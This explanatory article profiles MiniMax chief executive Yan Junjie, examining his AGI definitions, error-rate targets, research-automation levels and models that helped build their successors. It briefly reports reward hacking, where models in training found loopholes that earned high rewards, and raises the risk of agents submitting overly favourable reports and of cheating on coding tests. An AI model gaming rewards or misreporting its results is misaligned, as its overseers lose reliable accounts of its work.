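# Yan Junjie on what AGI means and how far away it is

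## Who is Yan Junjie, and what does he mean by AGI?

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰, born 1989) is a Chinese computer scientist who founded the AI company MiniMax in Shanghai and runs it as chief executive. He received his doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015. In a keynote speech that MiniMax (2025) published in English, he said he was among the first doctoral students in China to work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. He then rose to vice president at SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company whose software recognises faces and objects in images. Sun (2024), writing for the news site TMTPost, lists "general intelligence technologies" among his responsibilities there, whereas a profile of MiniMax in the AI newsletter Turing Post says general intelligence was not part of SenseTime's plan. Turing Post traces his interest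 in general intelligence partly to a 2014 internship at Baidu, where he saw speech recognition improve smoothly as the team added data and computing power, and partly to 2019, when OpenAI's software beat the best professional teams at Dota 2, a video game he plays himself.

Sun dates the founding of MiniMax to December 2021, but according to the company's draft stock market listing document, it was incorporated in June 2021 and began operating in January 2022. It listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its shares more than doubled that day. Six months later they had fallen 80% from their peak, and Yan gave up his salary until "AGI achieved", as Shen (2026) reported in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*. On a British podcast in November 2026, he said MiniMax also intends to keep releasing its models openly until AGI exists, according to DoNews' *MiniMax怎样实现AGI？*.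 How long either commitment lasts depends on what Yan would count as AGI.

Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can do the range of intellectual work people do, but few people agree on exactly what it is, as Scientific American noted in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Proposed tests for it vary widely. The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Neither Yan nor his company has said that AGI needs a body that could do this, and their definitions concern what can pass through a screen, a microphone or a loudspeaker.

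Two technical terms recur in them. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it for each. Mars Xue, a vice president of MiniMax, said at the Shanghai Forum, a Fudan University conference, that the previous generation of AI needed a new model for every new customer or task, whereas one model now serves them all (Xue, 2026). A multimodal model takes in and produces several kinds of content, or modalities, such as text, images, video and sound. One example is MiniMax-H3, which the company released in 2026. It accepts text, images, audio and video and makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who ran it on a laptop.

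### The definitions on record

In the same talk, Xue gave the most specific definition, saying that MiniMax had defined AGI since its first day as "an agent capable of passing generalized Turing Tests". In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The generalised version extends this to every channel through which people communicate. Xue listed these channels as language, visual content and audio, and said this was why MiniMax builds separate models for text, video and sound. Xue did not specify how long the conversation lasts, what the judge may ask or how many judges the machine has to fool, among other details a working test would need.

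Xue was speaking four years after the event, about a founder who was not on the stage. No known statement by Yan from 2022 or 2023 contains the phrase. The World Economic Forum's undated company profile, *MiniMax*, mentions combining text, voice and vision in one "universal large model engine" but does not mention a Turing test. The product history partly supports Xue's account. The listing document dates the launch of MiniMax's first text model to April 2022 and its first video model to August 2024, but gives two dates for the first speech model, December 2022 and November 2023. According to Turing Post, the team was running experiments on speech and on linking images with language before 2023. An early interest in several modalities is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone at MiniMax was using a Turing test to define AGI. The text of the talk may also contain errors. The organisers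 edited it from a recording that Xue did not review, and at one point it says MiniMax does "financial model research", presumably a mishearing of "foundation model".

Yan's own statement is narrower. On a call with investors in March 2026, he said that since the company's first day "the understanding of AGI must include dynamic inputs and dynamic outputs". "Dynamic" is almost certainly a mistake for "multimodal". Yan was answering a question about multimodality in Chinese, and the quotation comes from a machine-made English transcript, Futunn's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*. The Chinese words for "modality" (*mótài*) and "dynamic" (*dòngtài*) sound alike, and the transcript has similar slips elsewhere, such as "Conch" for the video model Hailuo, whose name means "conch". MiniMax warned listeners at the start of the call that the Chinese original takes precedence over the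 interpretation.

Turing Post quotes a cleaner version from Yan: "True general intelligence requires multimodal inputs and outputs", by which he meant language, images, audio and video. The newsletter does not say when or where he said it, but the remark may come from his December 2025 interview with Luo Yonghao, a Chinese entrepreneur and podcast host, which the newsletter draws on elsewhere. In either version, Yan states a requirement for AGI rather than a full definition.

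The broadest wording comes from the summary of MiniMax's listing document, in which the company commits itself to driving AI towards "performing the full range of human intellectual tasks" and mentions learning, reasoning, planning and generalising knowledge across domains. This is close to the textbook meaning of AGI, although the sentence does not use the term. Lawyers and bankers shape such documents, so the wording is weak evidence of how Yan himself would phrase the goal.

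In July 2026, the Thai news site RYT9 carried a report on the salary memo. The report defines AGI even more strictly, as AI that equals or surpasses humans in perception and reasoning in every respect. If Yan wrote that definition, he set a very high standard to meet before he is paid again, but the news agency may have added it for its readers.

Olive Song, a senior researcher at MiniMax, works on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In an interview included in *Intelligence with Everyone* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said, "We can only know the definition of AGI when we achieve it." Her view is hard to reconcile with Xue's account, in which the company had settled on a definition on its first day.

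### Two systems that divide the definitions

Suppose someone builds a system that works only in text but does original research as well as an expert. It would fail a generalised Turing test if the judge asked to talk by phone, and it would miss Yan's requirement of multimodal input and output. It would come much closer to meeting the wording of the listing document, because learning, reasoning, planning and generalising are most of what a researcher does and none of them needs a voice. A strict reader could object that the "full range" of intellectual tasks includes editing a film or judging a singer's performance. Even then, the system would only fall short on some tasks, which is a smaller failing than being the wrong kind of system.

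An AI companion might be able to keep up an hour-long video call, with a convincing face and voice, but be unable to do a day's office work. It would fail the listing document's standard. It would meet Yan's requirement of multimodality, but he never presented that as sufficient for AGI. Whether it passed the generalised Turing test would depend on the judge. Turing allowed the judge to ask about anything, so a judge who asked it to find the error in a set of accounts would soon expose it, while one who only wanted to chat would not.

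This is an old weakness of Turing's idea. More modalities do not remove it and may make it worse, because a warm voice and a responsive face give a judge more reasons to believe. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, argued that the traditional Turing test cannot reliably detect AGI and proposed a replacement.

MiniMax sells early forms of both systems. Its M2 language model is for coding and for agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job over many steps. Its Talkie and Xingye apps offer conversation with virtual characters, and they brought in 64% of the company's revenue in 2024 and 35% in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax also grades progress on five levels, from chatbots up to whole organizations. The text-only researcher would rank near the top of that scale and the companion near the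 bottom, whereas a lenient Turing test would reverse the order.

### Why Yan insists on multimodality

The text-only researcher is the hard case for Yan, because many people would call such a system AGI but his requirement rules it out. MiniMax's listing document gives one reason for the requirement: human interaction in the real world is "inherently multi-modal". That is a good reason to build products that can see and speak, but a weaker reason to make multimodality a condition of intelligence. People who are blind or deaf use fewer channels than others and are no less generally intelligent.

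On the March 2026 call, Yan made the stronger claim that combining modalities is "a fundamental prerequisite for continuously enhancing intelligence". On this view, a model that learns from pictures and sound as well as text will be more intelligent, and a text-only system would stall before it reached expert research. His example was a Google image generator that can both understand and create pictures. Xue made a similar point in more detail about Google's Nano Banana. Before it appeared, people judged image models by resolution and looks. Nano Banana could also recognize what a picture contained, including any writing in it, and people with no design training began to make presentation slides with image models.

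The example supports part of the claim by showing that a model which understands text and images makes more useful images. It does not show whether training on video or music makes a model better at mathematics, programming or research, and Yan gave no measurement of this on the call.

He also argued that each modality takes a long time to develop, because a company has to gather the data, then work out the methods, then find the people, and every step is slow. In January 2026, 杨 interviewed him for *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Yan said that OpenAI began its research on text around 2018 and on multimodal models around 2021, and that the American lead over China is smaller in multimodal work because there has been less time to build it up. This is a sensible reason for a Chinese start-up to invest in video, whether or not AGI needs it.

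Alex Yao, an analyst at JP Morgan, put the obvious objection to Yan on the call. A competitor might excel in one modality first and add the others later. Could that be the faster path, and MiniMax's the slower and more burdensome one? Yan replied that people had challenged the company on this since its first day. He described a plan in two phases. For four years MiniMax had built up each modality separately, and it was now starting to merge them, with the first results due in two models, M3 and Hailuo 3, in the first half of 2026. He granted that the approach makes research harder but called the difficulty necessary. The cost was bearable, he said, because teams reuse the same underlying technology across modalities, and MiniMax spends far less than the industry's giants. (It had an adjusted net loss of $250 million in 2025, on revenue of $79 million.)

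Yan's reply explains why MiniMax can pursue its strategy, but it doesn't quite answer Yao's question about speed. His plan also has more in common with the rival path than his tone suggested, since MiniMax also built its modalities separately and left merging them until later. But MiniMax worked on several at once, with fewer people and less computing power for each. Yao's question has some force given the state of the competition. Xue named OpenAI and Anthropic as the frontier leaders, and Anthropic became known for language models, not video or music.

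The merging has taken longer than a single generation of models. MiniMax was still working to combine its language and video models in November 2026, according to a report on the podcast interview, *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* (杨, 2026). The company wants to build an agent that can plan and finish a complex project instead of producing separate pieces of text and film. Such a system would be a fairer test of Yan's claim than an image generator, because it would show whether the added modalities improve the planning.

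### Who AGI is for

Yan talks more often about who should benefit from AGI than about what it is. In his July 2025 keynote he said that AGI "must serve the many, not the few", that no single company would build it alone, and that it should belong to everyone. He repeated the point about ownership on the November 2026 podcast, adding that no one country should own it either. These views are about how AGI should be shared and don't define it, since a system that belonged to one firm could still pass every test described above and count as AGI.

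Yan told the Global Times that if AGI is to be realised, it is bound to be infrastructure for all humanity. He was answering a question about competition and barriers in foreign markets, and gave this as the reason MiniMax had planned to sell worldwide from the start. In that context, the remark doesn't seem to be a condition that a system has to meet to count as AGI.

Turing Post stresses the "with" in the company's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", which it takes to mean that AI should be a partner in people's work and not just a service they receive. Yan has cited his grandfather, who wanted to write a book, as an inspiration. On its page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, MiniMax also speaks of "building artificial general intelligence with everyone". In *3 billion interactions*, about two and a half years after its founding, MiniMax called this vision the most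 efficient way to achieve AGI, and the only one, because users' participation and feedback lead to better intelligence.

That is a claim about the route to AGI, and MiniMax no longer makes it so strongly. Xue told the Shanghai Forum that user traffic matters little in this industry and that the model's intelligence drives everything else. Yan has also rejected the idea that more users make a better model. In another undated quotation, in Turing Post, he said that MiniMax optimises for what its models can do rather than for its number of monthly users.

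## Why does he measure progress by falling error rates?

In 2024, Yan measured a model's ability by how often it got things wrong. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, he told a roundtable that many Chinese models had error rates of around 60–70%, compared with 30–40% for OpenAI's GPT-4. He called reducing errors the most critical issue for large models, and said that work on training efficiency, new network structures and alignment (making models behave as people intend) all served this aim (Sun, 2024, *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax*). He wanted error rates in single digits within six months to a year, so that models could truly help people with their tasks.

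As far as the reports show, he did not mention AGI in these remarks. He tied errors to usefulness and to business, since a high error rate puts users off. Sun (2024) reported in *MiniMax Unveils Its First AI HD Video Generation Model* that, at MiniMax's partner day on 31 August 2024, he named three technical challenges: reducing errors, handling inputs and outputs of unlimited length, and multimodality. MiniMax did discuss the route to AGI in its own account of that day, but it described that route as users' participation and feedback.

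Liu Hua, a vice president of MiniMax, came closer to connecting the two ideas that December. He told journalists that the previous generation of GPT models had an error rate of about 30%, which made them unsuitable for some serious production work. *MiniMax Talks About the Survival Battle of Large Models* (Huang, 2024) reports that he thought the rate should ideally be 2–3% for models to enter production, research and design. Most definitions of AGI would include scientific research, but Liu was talking about which jobs a company could trust a model to do.

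### Why a few percentage points matter

When a model improves from 70% to 97% correct, its score rises by about two fifths, but its error rate falls by nine tenths, from 30% to 3%. The person who has to find and fix the errors will notice the drop in errors more.

A model can become useful by making fewer errors, without gaining any new ability. In an invented example, an analyst needs an hour to write a report and 40 minutes to check a model's draft, and has to start again if the draft is bad. Using the model then takes 40 minutes plus an hour multiplied by the error rate. At an error rate of 65%, that averages 79 minutes, which is slower than working without the model. At 35% it averages 61 minutes, which is about the same, and at 5% it averages 43 minutes, which saves 17. If checking took only ten minutes, even the model with the 65% error rate would save time.

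The effect is larger when a task has many steps. If each step fails independently with probability *e*, and one failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. This is an illustration, not Yan's own calculation.

| Error rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Steps at which success is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1% | almost none | 1.6 |
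| 5% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 27 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 69 |

When errors are already rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of finishing. For an agent, going from 5% to 2.5% raises that length from 14 steps to 27, even though it looks like a small gain on a test of single questions.

In December 2025 Yan told Laurence Burns, an investment manager at Scottish Mortgage, that the best Chinese models had reached about 95% of the performance of the top American ones at a tenth of the cost. In their podcast interview of November 2026, covered in 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), he said the last 5% might be much harder than the first 95%. He did not say what the percentage measured. If it meant that a Chinese model got each step right 95% as often as its American rival, then by the same arithmetic it would finish ten-step tasks 60% as often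 and fifty-step tasks 8% as often.

The formula is too simple in two ways. First, errors tend to cluster, because a model that misreads its instructions will probably get every later step wrong, while one that understands them may make no mistakes at all. If all the errors behind a 5% average fell in one task out of twenty, ten-step tasks would succeed 95% of the time, not 60%. Second, agents can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that makes errors at 5% of steps but fixes four out of five of them does as well as one with an error rate of 1%. Yan told Burns that he wants agents to check their own results over long tasks, and such checking could improve reliability as much as making fewer mistakes would. But some mistakes, such as sending the wrong payment, can't be repaired.

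### How the 2024 target fared

The known reports of Yan's remarks don't include which tasks he meant, so it is hard to say what his percentages measured. They can't have come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 75% wrong, and Yan's figure for many Chinese models would put them barely above that level. In a comparison MiniMax published with its own MiniMax-Text-01 in early 2025, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, got 14.3% of MMLU wrong, less than half the rate Yan had given for GPT-4. He may have been thinking of an internal test or a general impression from harder tasks.

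The comparison can also be used to check Yan's target, because it dates from near the start of the period he had named, January to July 2025. Among the eight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on MMLU, at 11.4%, followed by MiniMax's model at 11.5%. None had reached single digits, but OpenAI had already reported an error rate of about 8% for o1, a stronger model that MiniMax left out. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 22% wrong and GPT-4o 25.6%. On easier tests, such as school arithmetic problems, the best models already had single-digit error rates before Yan spoke. The industry had therefore already met his target on easier tests but was far from it on MMLU-Pro, and nobody can judge the forecast without knowing which kind of test he meant.

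His implied hope that Chinese companies would catch up with GPT-4 fared better. He had put their models' error rates at about twice GPT-4's. All three Chinese models in the comparison (MiniMax's, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5) made fewer errors than GPT-4o on MMLU, and DeepSeek-V3 also did so on MMLU-Pro, but by then OpenAI had released o1.

According to 范东成's *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (2026), foreign models held the first six places in September 2026 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The best Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, came seventh. The ranking doesn't show how often any model fails, so it can't settle whether error rates ever fell to Yan's single digits.

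Even if Yan had named a test, it would have become less useful over time. As models improve, a fixed set of questions gets easier for them, and some of the questions end up in training data. Developers then move to harder tests, and the error rate rises again even though the models have improved. By early 2026 much of the attention had moved to SWE-bench, in which models fix real faults in open-source software. On the March 2026 investor call, Yan said that MiniMax's M2.5 had set an industry record on SWE-bench Verified, a version of that test.

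An average error rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Willison (2026), in *3 posts tagged “minimax”*, welcomed a fresh run of SWE-bench that February because the results did not come from the AI companies. The full set has 2,294 problems from 12 software projects, and 850 of them come from one project, Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django problems therefore carry more than a third of the weight in any average error rate on the full set. A company whose programmers never use Django would learn less from that average than its precision suggests.

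MiniMax also found that a low error rate in a familiar setting did not reliably predict performance in an unfamiliar one. Its models did well on benchmarks but worse in production, and the team traced the gap to how the models adapted to the environment they ran in, according to Turing Post's interview with MiniMax researcher Olive Song. The team now systematically varies those environments during training, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

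An average also treats every error alike. A model that misplaces a comma in 2% of its reports has the same error rate as one that invents a figure in 2% of them. MiniMax uses agents throughout the company, and Yan told investors that even the best models still fall short in many areas, which are the ones with the highest economic and practical value, according to Futunn's transcript. If so, the remaining errors matter more than those already removed, and a falling average would make models look closer to replacing valuable work than they are.

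Yan seems to have dropped the measure himself. In his known statements after 2024, he never uses an error rate to measure AI's progress. When he returned to the Shanghai conference in July 2025, just as his year ran out, he pointed instead to how much of MiniMax's code and data analysis AI now handled. The transcript the company published does not mention error rates. He did not mention them to Yang in January 2026 either, when he named AI that does AI research as the next breakthrough. The occasions and questions differed, so his silence doesn't prove that he changed his mind.

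### Work that has no error rate

In December 2025 Yan claimed more broadly that models will match or beat the best humans at whatever can be quantified. This fits how companies now train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's high-scoring attempts at a task. In his July 2025 speech Yan said reinforcement learning was giving strong results in coding environments, agent systems and games, and that AI can keep improving where it has clear goals and rich interaction. Programming suits the method well because software can run a program and check within seconds whether it passes its tests.

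Each attempt uses computing power. Yan told Burns that this is why MiniMax works so hard to make its models cheap to run, because the same budget then pays for more practice. He suggested that the company might one day have the world's largest system for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from its initial data. But the model's attempts have to be scored, and for some work there is no reliable way to do that.

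Yan conceded this on the March 2026 call. He said office work is more complex than programming because it spans many professions and needs more intricate tools. He added that its tasks often include "unverifiable elements", which make it harder to improve the underlying models. (The machine-made transcript has "other learning tasks" here, but the surrounding sentences are about office work.) He was still highly confident of rapid progress in office work.

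His own examples of office work included financial reports and presentations. Software can check whether the figures in a report add up. It can't check in the same way whether the report explains a bad quarter honestly, or whether a presentation dwells on the right point, and experienced people will disagree about both. A company can use an answer key both to count a model's errors and to train them away, so without one it loses its way of measuring errors and its best way of reducing them. Error rates will therefore tend to fall fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. An average over those tasks will overstate progress towards AGI, at least if AGI means the full range of intellectual work.

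A company can try to get round this by asking experts to grade a thousand presentations, or training a second model to grade them, and using the grades as a score. This extends what can be quantified, and Yan's claim along with it. But the model may learn what pleases the grader. A presentation that wins high marks by looking confident, for example, would lower the measured error rate but leave the audience worse informed. Song's team had a version of this problem when models in training found loopholes that earned high rewards, which Turing Post says forced the team to rethink alignment from scratch.

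Being able to quantify a result isn't enough for training, either. The profit from a business strategy is a number, but it arrives years later, depends partly on luck, and can't be collected a million times. Yan's claim is most plausible where scoring is quick, takes few resources and can be repeated. If the claim covers everything that can be quantified, it is much bolder. It is also hard to refute, because a defender can always blame a failure on the task not having been quantified properly.

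By November 2026 Yan was describing AGI as AI that develops new theories and that scientific breakthroughs mainly depend on. A low error rate is an odd criterion for such an AI, because there is no known answer to check a new theory against, although an experiment or a proof may confirm it later. Liu's 2–3% makes sense for the routine parts of research, such as running an analysis correctly. But a scientist who is wrong in 99 ideas out of a hundred can still have a distinguished career if the remaining one is important and the scientist can tell which it is.

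## What part does he expect models to play in research?

Yan expects models to do a growing share of research, starting with the research that produces better models. He describes the stages using OpenAI's five levels, which MiniMax's listing document reproduces with attribution. On the March 2026 investor call, a UBS analyst asked about talk of agents replacing software companies. Before answering, Yan explained the top three levels in his own words, according to Futunn's transcript.

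| Level | OpenAI's name | OpenAI's description | Yan's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | None on the call |
| L2 | Reasoners | AI with human-level problem solving | None on the call |
| L3 | Agents | AI that can take actions | An ordinary agent of today |
| L4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | A colleague who can do what one researcher does alone |
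| L5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Intelligence that coordinates the work of many people |

Yan's example was MiniMax's main job, building a more advanced model. That requires developing new algorithms, running experiments, speeding up training, processing a lot of data and maintaining many machines, so it needs many people. He placed L4 at work that a single researcher can finish independently, such as running experiments based on a research paper or finding an efficient solution to a hard engineering problem. L5 means combining all these people's separate tasks to produce a finished model. Yan named no job for L3, but he said L4 goes beyond "deterministic tasks", so L3 presumably covers work with fixed steps, such as converting a batch of data to a new format or restarting a crashed machine.

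Yan's L4 is stricter than OpenAI's because he wants the model to complete the task by itself. OpenAI's definition only requires that AI aid invention, so a model that suggests useful ideas to a chemist could qualify. But Yan's L4 is also looser, since his list includes experiments based on someone else's paper, which may need no invention. At L5, OpenAI's description suggests an AI that could replace an organization, while Yan's seems to leave the people in place and have the AI direct them. That difference may come from the interpreter or the machine transcript.

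MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* blurs the top two levels. It forecasts "L4 to L5" intelligence in coding and describes both levels as a "colleague-level partner", which is how Yan defines L4 alone. A good research assistant would therefore meet the forecast even if it didn't coordinate anybody.

### The feedback loop

The levels matter to MiniMax because a model that can do research could help to build the next model. Staff use their newest model for coding, data analysis and labelling training examples. This saves time, so the same number of researchers can run more experiments. They build the best results into the next model, which does the same jobs better, and the cycle repeats.

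Yan described this loop in his July 2025 keynote, which MiniMax published. He said that people are naturally limited in how fast they can learn and work, whereas improved models help the company build even better ones. AI now supported or generated over 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis, he said. He added that models now handled basic labelling, while the human labellers had moved on to supervision and to teaching models how to reason.

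By January 2026 he expected models to do more than assist with research. He told 杨 that the next breakthrough would be an "AI researcher", meaning AI that makes AI, and that some in the industry expected radical change in 2027. He listed autonomous exploration, autonomous learning and larger-scale reinforcement learning as parts of this breakthrough. Exploration is a researcher's job, but the other two are ways for a model to improve, so he seems to be describing both a role for AI and a method of training it. In the same interview he said MiniMax routinely used AI tools to make synthetic training data, while human experts checked its quality and direction.

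An AI researcher in the full sense would have to choose some of that direction itself. According to 字母AI, Yan said in his November 2026 podcast interview that he wants agents that set their own goals over long tasks. That goes beyond his L4 examples, in which someone else could have chosen the paper or the engineering problem.

On the March 2026 call, Yan said that MiniMax staff at first taught the company's internal agents, which it calls "agent interns", how to do tasks. Increasingly, he said, staff watched how the agents did them and were sometimes surprised.

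Xue went further at the Shanghai Forum, saying that coding had passed a "self-recursive threshold" at the end of 2025 and that progress had sped up as a result. Xue expected office skills, such as making presentations, to follow within one or two years. Xue also said that an L4 model would first join the research on its successor. Yet earlier in the talk, Xue had placed coding only "very close to L3". If both statements are right, the self-recursive loop began before models reached L4, the level Xue associated with it.

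That is possible, because routine help with code can speed up research even if the model never has an original idea. But progress accelerates only if the help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. If each new model makes researchers 20% faster than the last one did, but each further step of progress takes 30% more work, then each generation takes about 8% longer than the one before, even though the models help more every time. Xue's evidence was that coding models improved faster in 2026, but more money and computing power could also explain that.

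MiniMax's release dates don't show whether its research is speeding up. Yan told investors the company had launched M2, M2.1 and M2.5 within 108 days. M3 followed in June 2026 and M4 in December, so the gap between major models grew. But M4 has about twelve times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as M2, and a bigger model takes longer to build.

### What MiniMax's percentages measure

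Yan didn't explain how he got the figures in his speech, and "supported or generated" covers very different uses of AI, from accepting an automatic suggestion for the end of a line to asking an agent to write a whole program. AI's share can also rise without reducing anyone's work. If a team keeps writing 300 lines a day and AI adds 700 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 70%, but the team is as busy as before.

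Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI would not measure how much faster the research went. If programming took up 30% of a project and AI cut that time to nothing, the project would finish about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose the question, wait for the training runs and interpret the results. AI would help more if faster coding let them try ideas they would once have skipped, but the share of code doesn't measure that either.

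In Futunn's transcript, Yan says agent interns cover more than 90% of the workforce, but the annual report says they support "nearly 90%" of employees. The written report is the safer source. Both figures measure how many people the interns reach, so an employee who has an agent screen a few job applications may count as much as a researcher who runs experiments with one all day.

Yan told Yang that MiniMax's way of working let a team of nearly 400 produce as much as a thousand people would. He credited both the agents and the organisation, which expects product managers to understand algorithms and write code. He offered no comparison with a similar company that worked without agents, which he would need to separate the two effects.

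### Models that worked on their successors

*MiniMax M2.7* (March 2026) describes the company's first model to take a deep part in its own development. A researcher on the reinforcement learning team first discusses an idea with an agent. The agent then reviews the literature, prepares the data, runs and monitors the experiment, reads the logs and fixes faulty code. The researcher steps in for critical decisions. MiniMax said the model does 30–50% of this work. If the model did its part instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go between 1.4 and 2 times as fast.

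In another test, M2.7 worked alone for more than 100 rounds to improve a model's programming. It changed the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but not the model's training. In each round it studied failures, made a change, ran the tests and kept the change only if the results improved. It found better settings for how the model picks its words, wrote more specific working guidelines and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%.

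This is real engineering, and much of it is work that people find tedious. But anyone who tries 100 changes and keeps the ones that raise a score will keep some that were just lucky. The usual safeguard is to test the result on a second set of problems that wasn't used to choose the changes, and MiniMax doesn't mention one in its account. M2.7 also entered 22 machine-learning competitions and won medals in 66.6% of them, averaged over three runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 won medals in 75.7%.

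Like MiniMax, OpenAI's team used early versions of its model, GPT-5.3 Codex, to find bugs during its training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*.

In June 2026, MiniMax tested its M3 model on tasks close to Yan's two examples of L4. MiniMax asked M3 to reproduce a prize-winning paper on how language models change during fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). M3 ran for nearly 12 hours without help, completed the core experiments and produced 23 figures. It also spent about 24 hours speeding up a matrix multiplication program for Nvidia chips, a job that MiniMax said takes an experienced team one to two weeks. In 147 attempts, M3 raised the program's use of the chip from 7.6% of its peak to 71.3%. Its best version came on attempt 145, long after most other models had stopped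 making progress.

MiniMax pointed out that real research rarely has such a clear target, and added a more open task. M3 had 12 hours to turn four models that had finished only their initial training into assistants competent at mathematics, science, coding and tool use. It had to decide which data to create and how to train the models on them. M3 scored 0.37, behind Opus 4.7 at 0.42 and GPT-5.5 at 0.39.

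Taken literally, Yan's examples imply that M3 had reached L4, yet six months later he was explaining why it had disappointed. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that M3 scored 19 on the Artificial Analysis index and M4 scored 47. On Terminal-Bench-Science, M3 scored below 1% and M4 scored 43%. A colleague has to be dependable across many tasks, so Yan's definition would be more useful if it included how often the model must succeed.

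The loop went further with M4, whose early versions helped to build data, refine the reinforcement learning, improve the infrastructure and monitor training, according to Phoenix Tech, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. About 15% of the computing power for post-training research and development was spent on having models improve themselves and later models. This is a better measure than a share of code because it is clear what the 15% is a share of, but it still measures input rather than results. In its announcement of M4, MiniMax listed "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) among the areas where it said the model stands at the frontier of Chinese and open-source AI.

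At MiniMax's partner day on 6 December 2026, Yan mostly credited people and organisation for the jump from M3 to M4. He said that only one department had worked on the language model behind M3, and that the whole company then reorganised around that goal. It had also rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year. He said the model improved fastest when human specialists helped to improve it directly, rather than just supplying data and tests. The agent interns had already reached about nine in ten employees in March, but M3 still fell short.

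### What still separates the models from L4 and L5

The closest thing to L5 that MiniMax has described is the Agent Team in MiniMax Code, its programming product. The team's agents split a large job into stages and work on several stages at once. Some agents produce the work and others check it, and MiniMax said the team can run for days without human intervention. Yan's L5 centers on making many workers' pieces fit together, but these agents coordinate with one another, not with the many people in his example. MiniMax also reported no test of the team in its announcement on anything as large as building a model.

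When it launched M4, MiniMax showed the model building a desktop web browser from an empty folder. Phoenix Tech reported that M4 worked for 24 hours, used its tools more than 4,000 times and wrote about 120,000 lines of code. The job took persistence, because one early mistake can break whatever is built on it. But browsers already exist, and public standards describe how they should behave, so M4 had a clear target and needed little invention. The browser is therefore better evidence for L4 as Yan described it, where a researcher solves a hard engineering problem, than for L4 in OpenAI's sense or for the "algorithmic innovation" that Yan listed among the jobs involved in building a model.

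Outside tests suggest that M4 is not yet dependable even at engineering. IT之家 reports that it scored 33% on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, which tests coding across whole software projects. That beat three Chinese rivals, the best of which scored 28%. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, M4 scored 56%, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 68%. The tasks in these tests are set in advance, so the results are relevant to L3 and the engineering side of L4, but show little about whether a model can choose a good research question.

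Yan's loop also depends on results that researchers can trust. In one coding test of M3 and its rivals, MiniMax told the models not to fetch outside information, monitored their commands for cheating and blocked any that broke the rule. A company can tolerate many failed experiments if it knows that they failed. But if its researchers rely on an agent's overly favourable report, they may build a useless method into the next model and then use that model to run the next round of experiments.

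## How far away does he think AGI is, and has his view changed?

In his known statements, Yan has never given a year for AGI. He has said that it will come and has put dates on nearer things, such as popular apps, cheaper models and better coding agents. According to 字母AI's account of his November 2026 podcast interview, when he founded MiniMax he was sure AGI was worth building but didn't know when it would arrive. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed his timetable. He decided that infrastructure, data and models had to grow further and faster than he had planned, but the account doesn't give the old timetable or the new one.

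Yan was looking back over four years. He has no known statement made in 2023 about when AGI would arrive, though Chinese interviews from that year may exist. His dated forecasts begin in mid-2024. The table leaves out his forecast about error rates.

| Date | Occasion | What he expected | By when | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Shanghai AI conference | A "killer app" on the scale of WeChat or TikTok | July 2027 at the earliest | Arguably too cautious, given ChatGPT's growth |
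| July 2025 | Shanghai AI conference | AGI | No date | Open |
| July 2025 | Same speech | Another tenfold fall in the cost of running leading models | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | Open; MiniMax more than halved its own cost in two months |
| January 2026 | Global Times interview | An "AI researcher" as the next breakthrough | No date of his own | Open |
| March 2026 | Investor call | L4 to L5 intelligence in programming | 2026, "with high probability" | Some L4 tasks done; MiniMax has not shown L5 |
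| March 2026 | Investor call | Office work advancing as fast as programming did in 2025 | 2026 | Hard to score without a measure |
| March 2026 | Investor call | Longer finished videos, and video made almost in real time | 2026 | Real-time video arrived; MiniMax's own clips are still short |
| May 2026 | Government press briefing | "A major leap forward" for Chinese AI | 2026 | M4 improved greatly on M3, but he set no measure |
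| November 2026 | British podcast | AGI, when science relies mainly on AI for new breakthroughs | No date | Open |

### Forecasts about apps, costs and AGI

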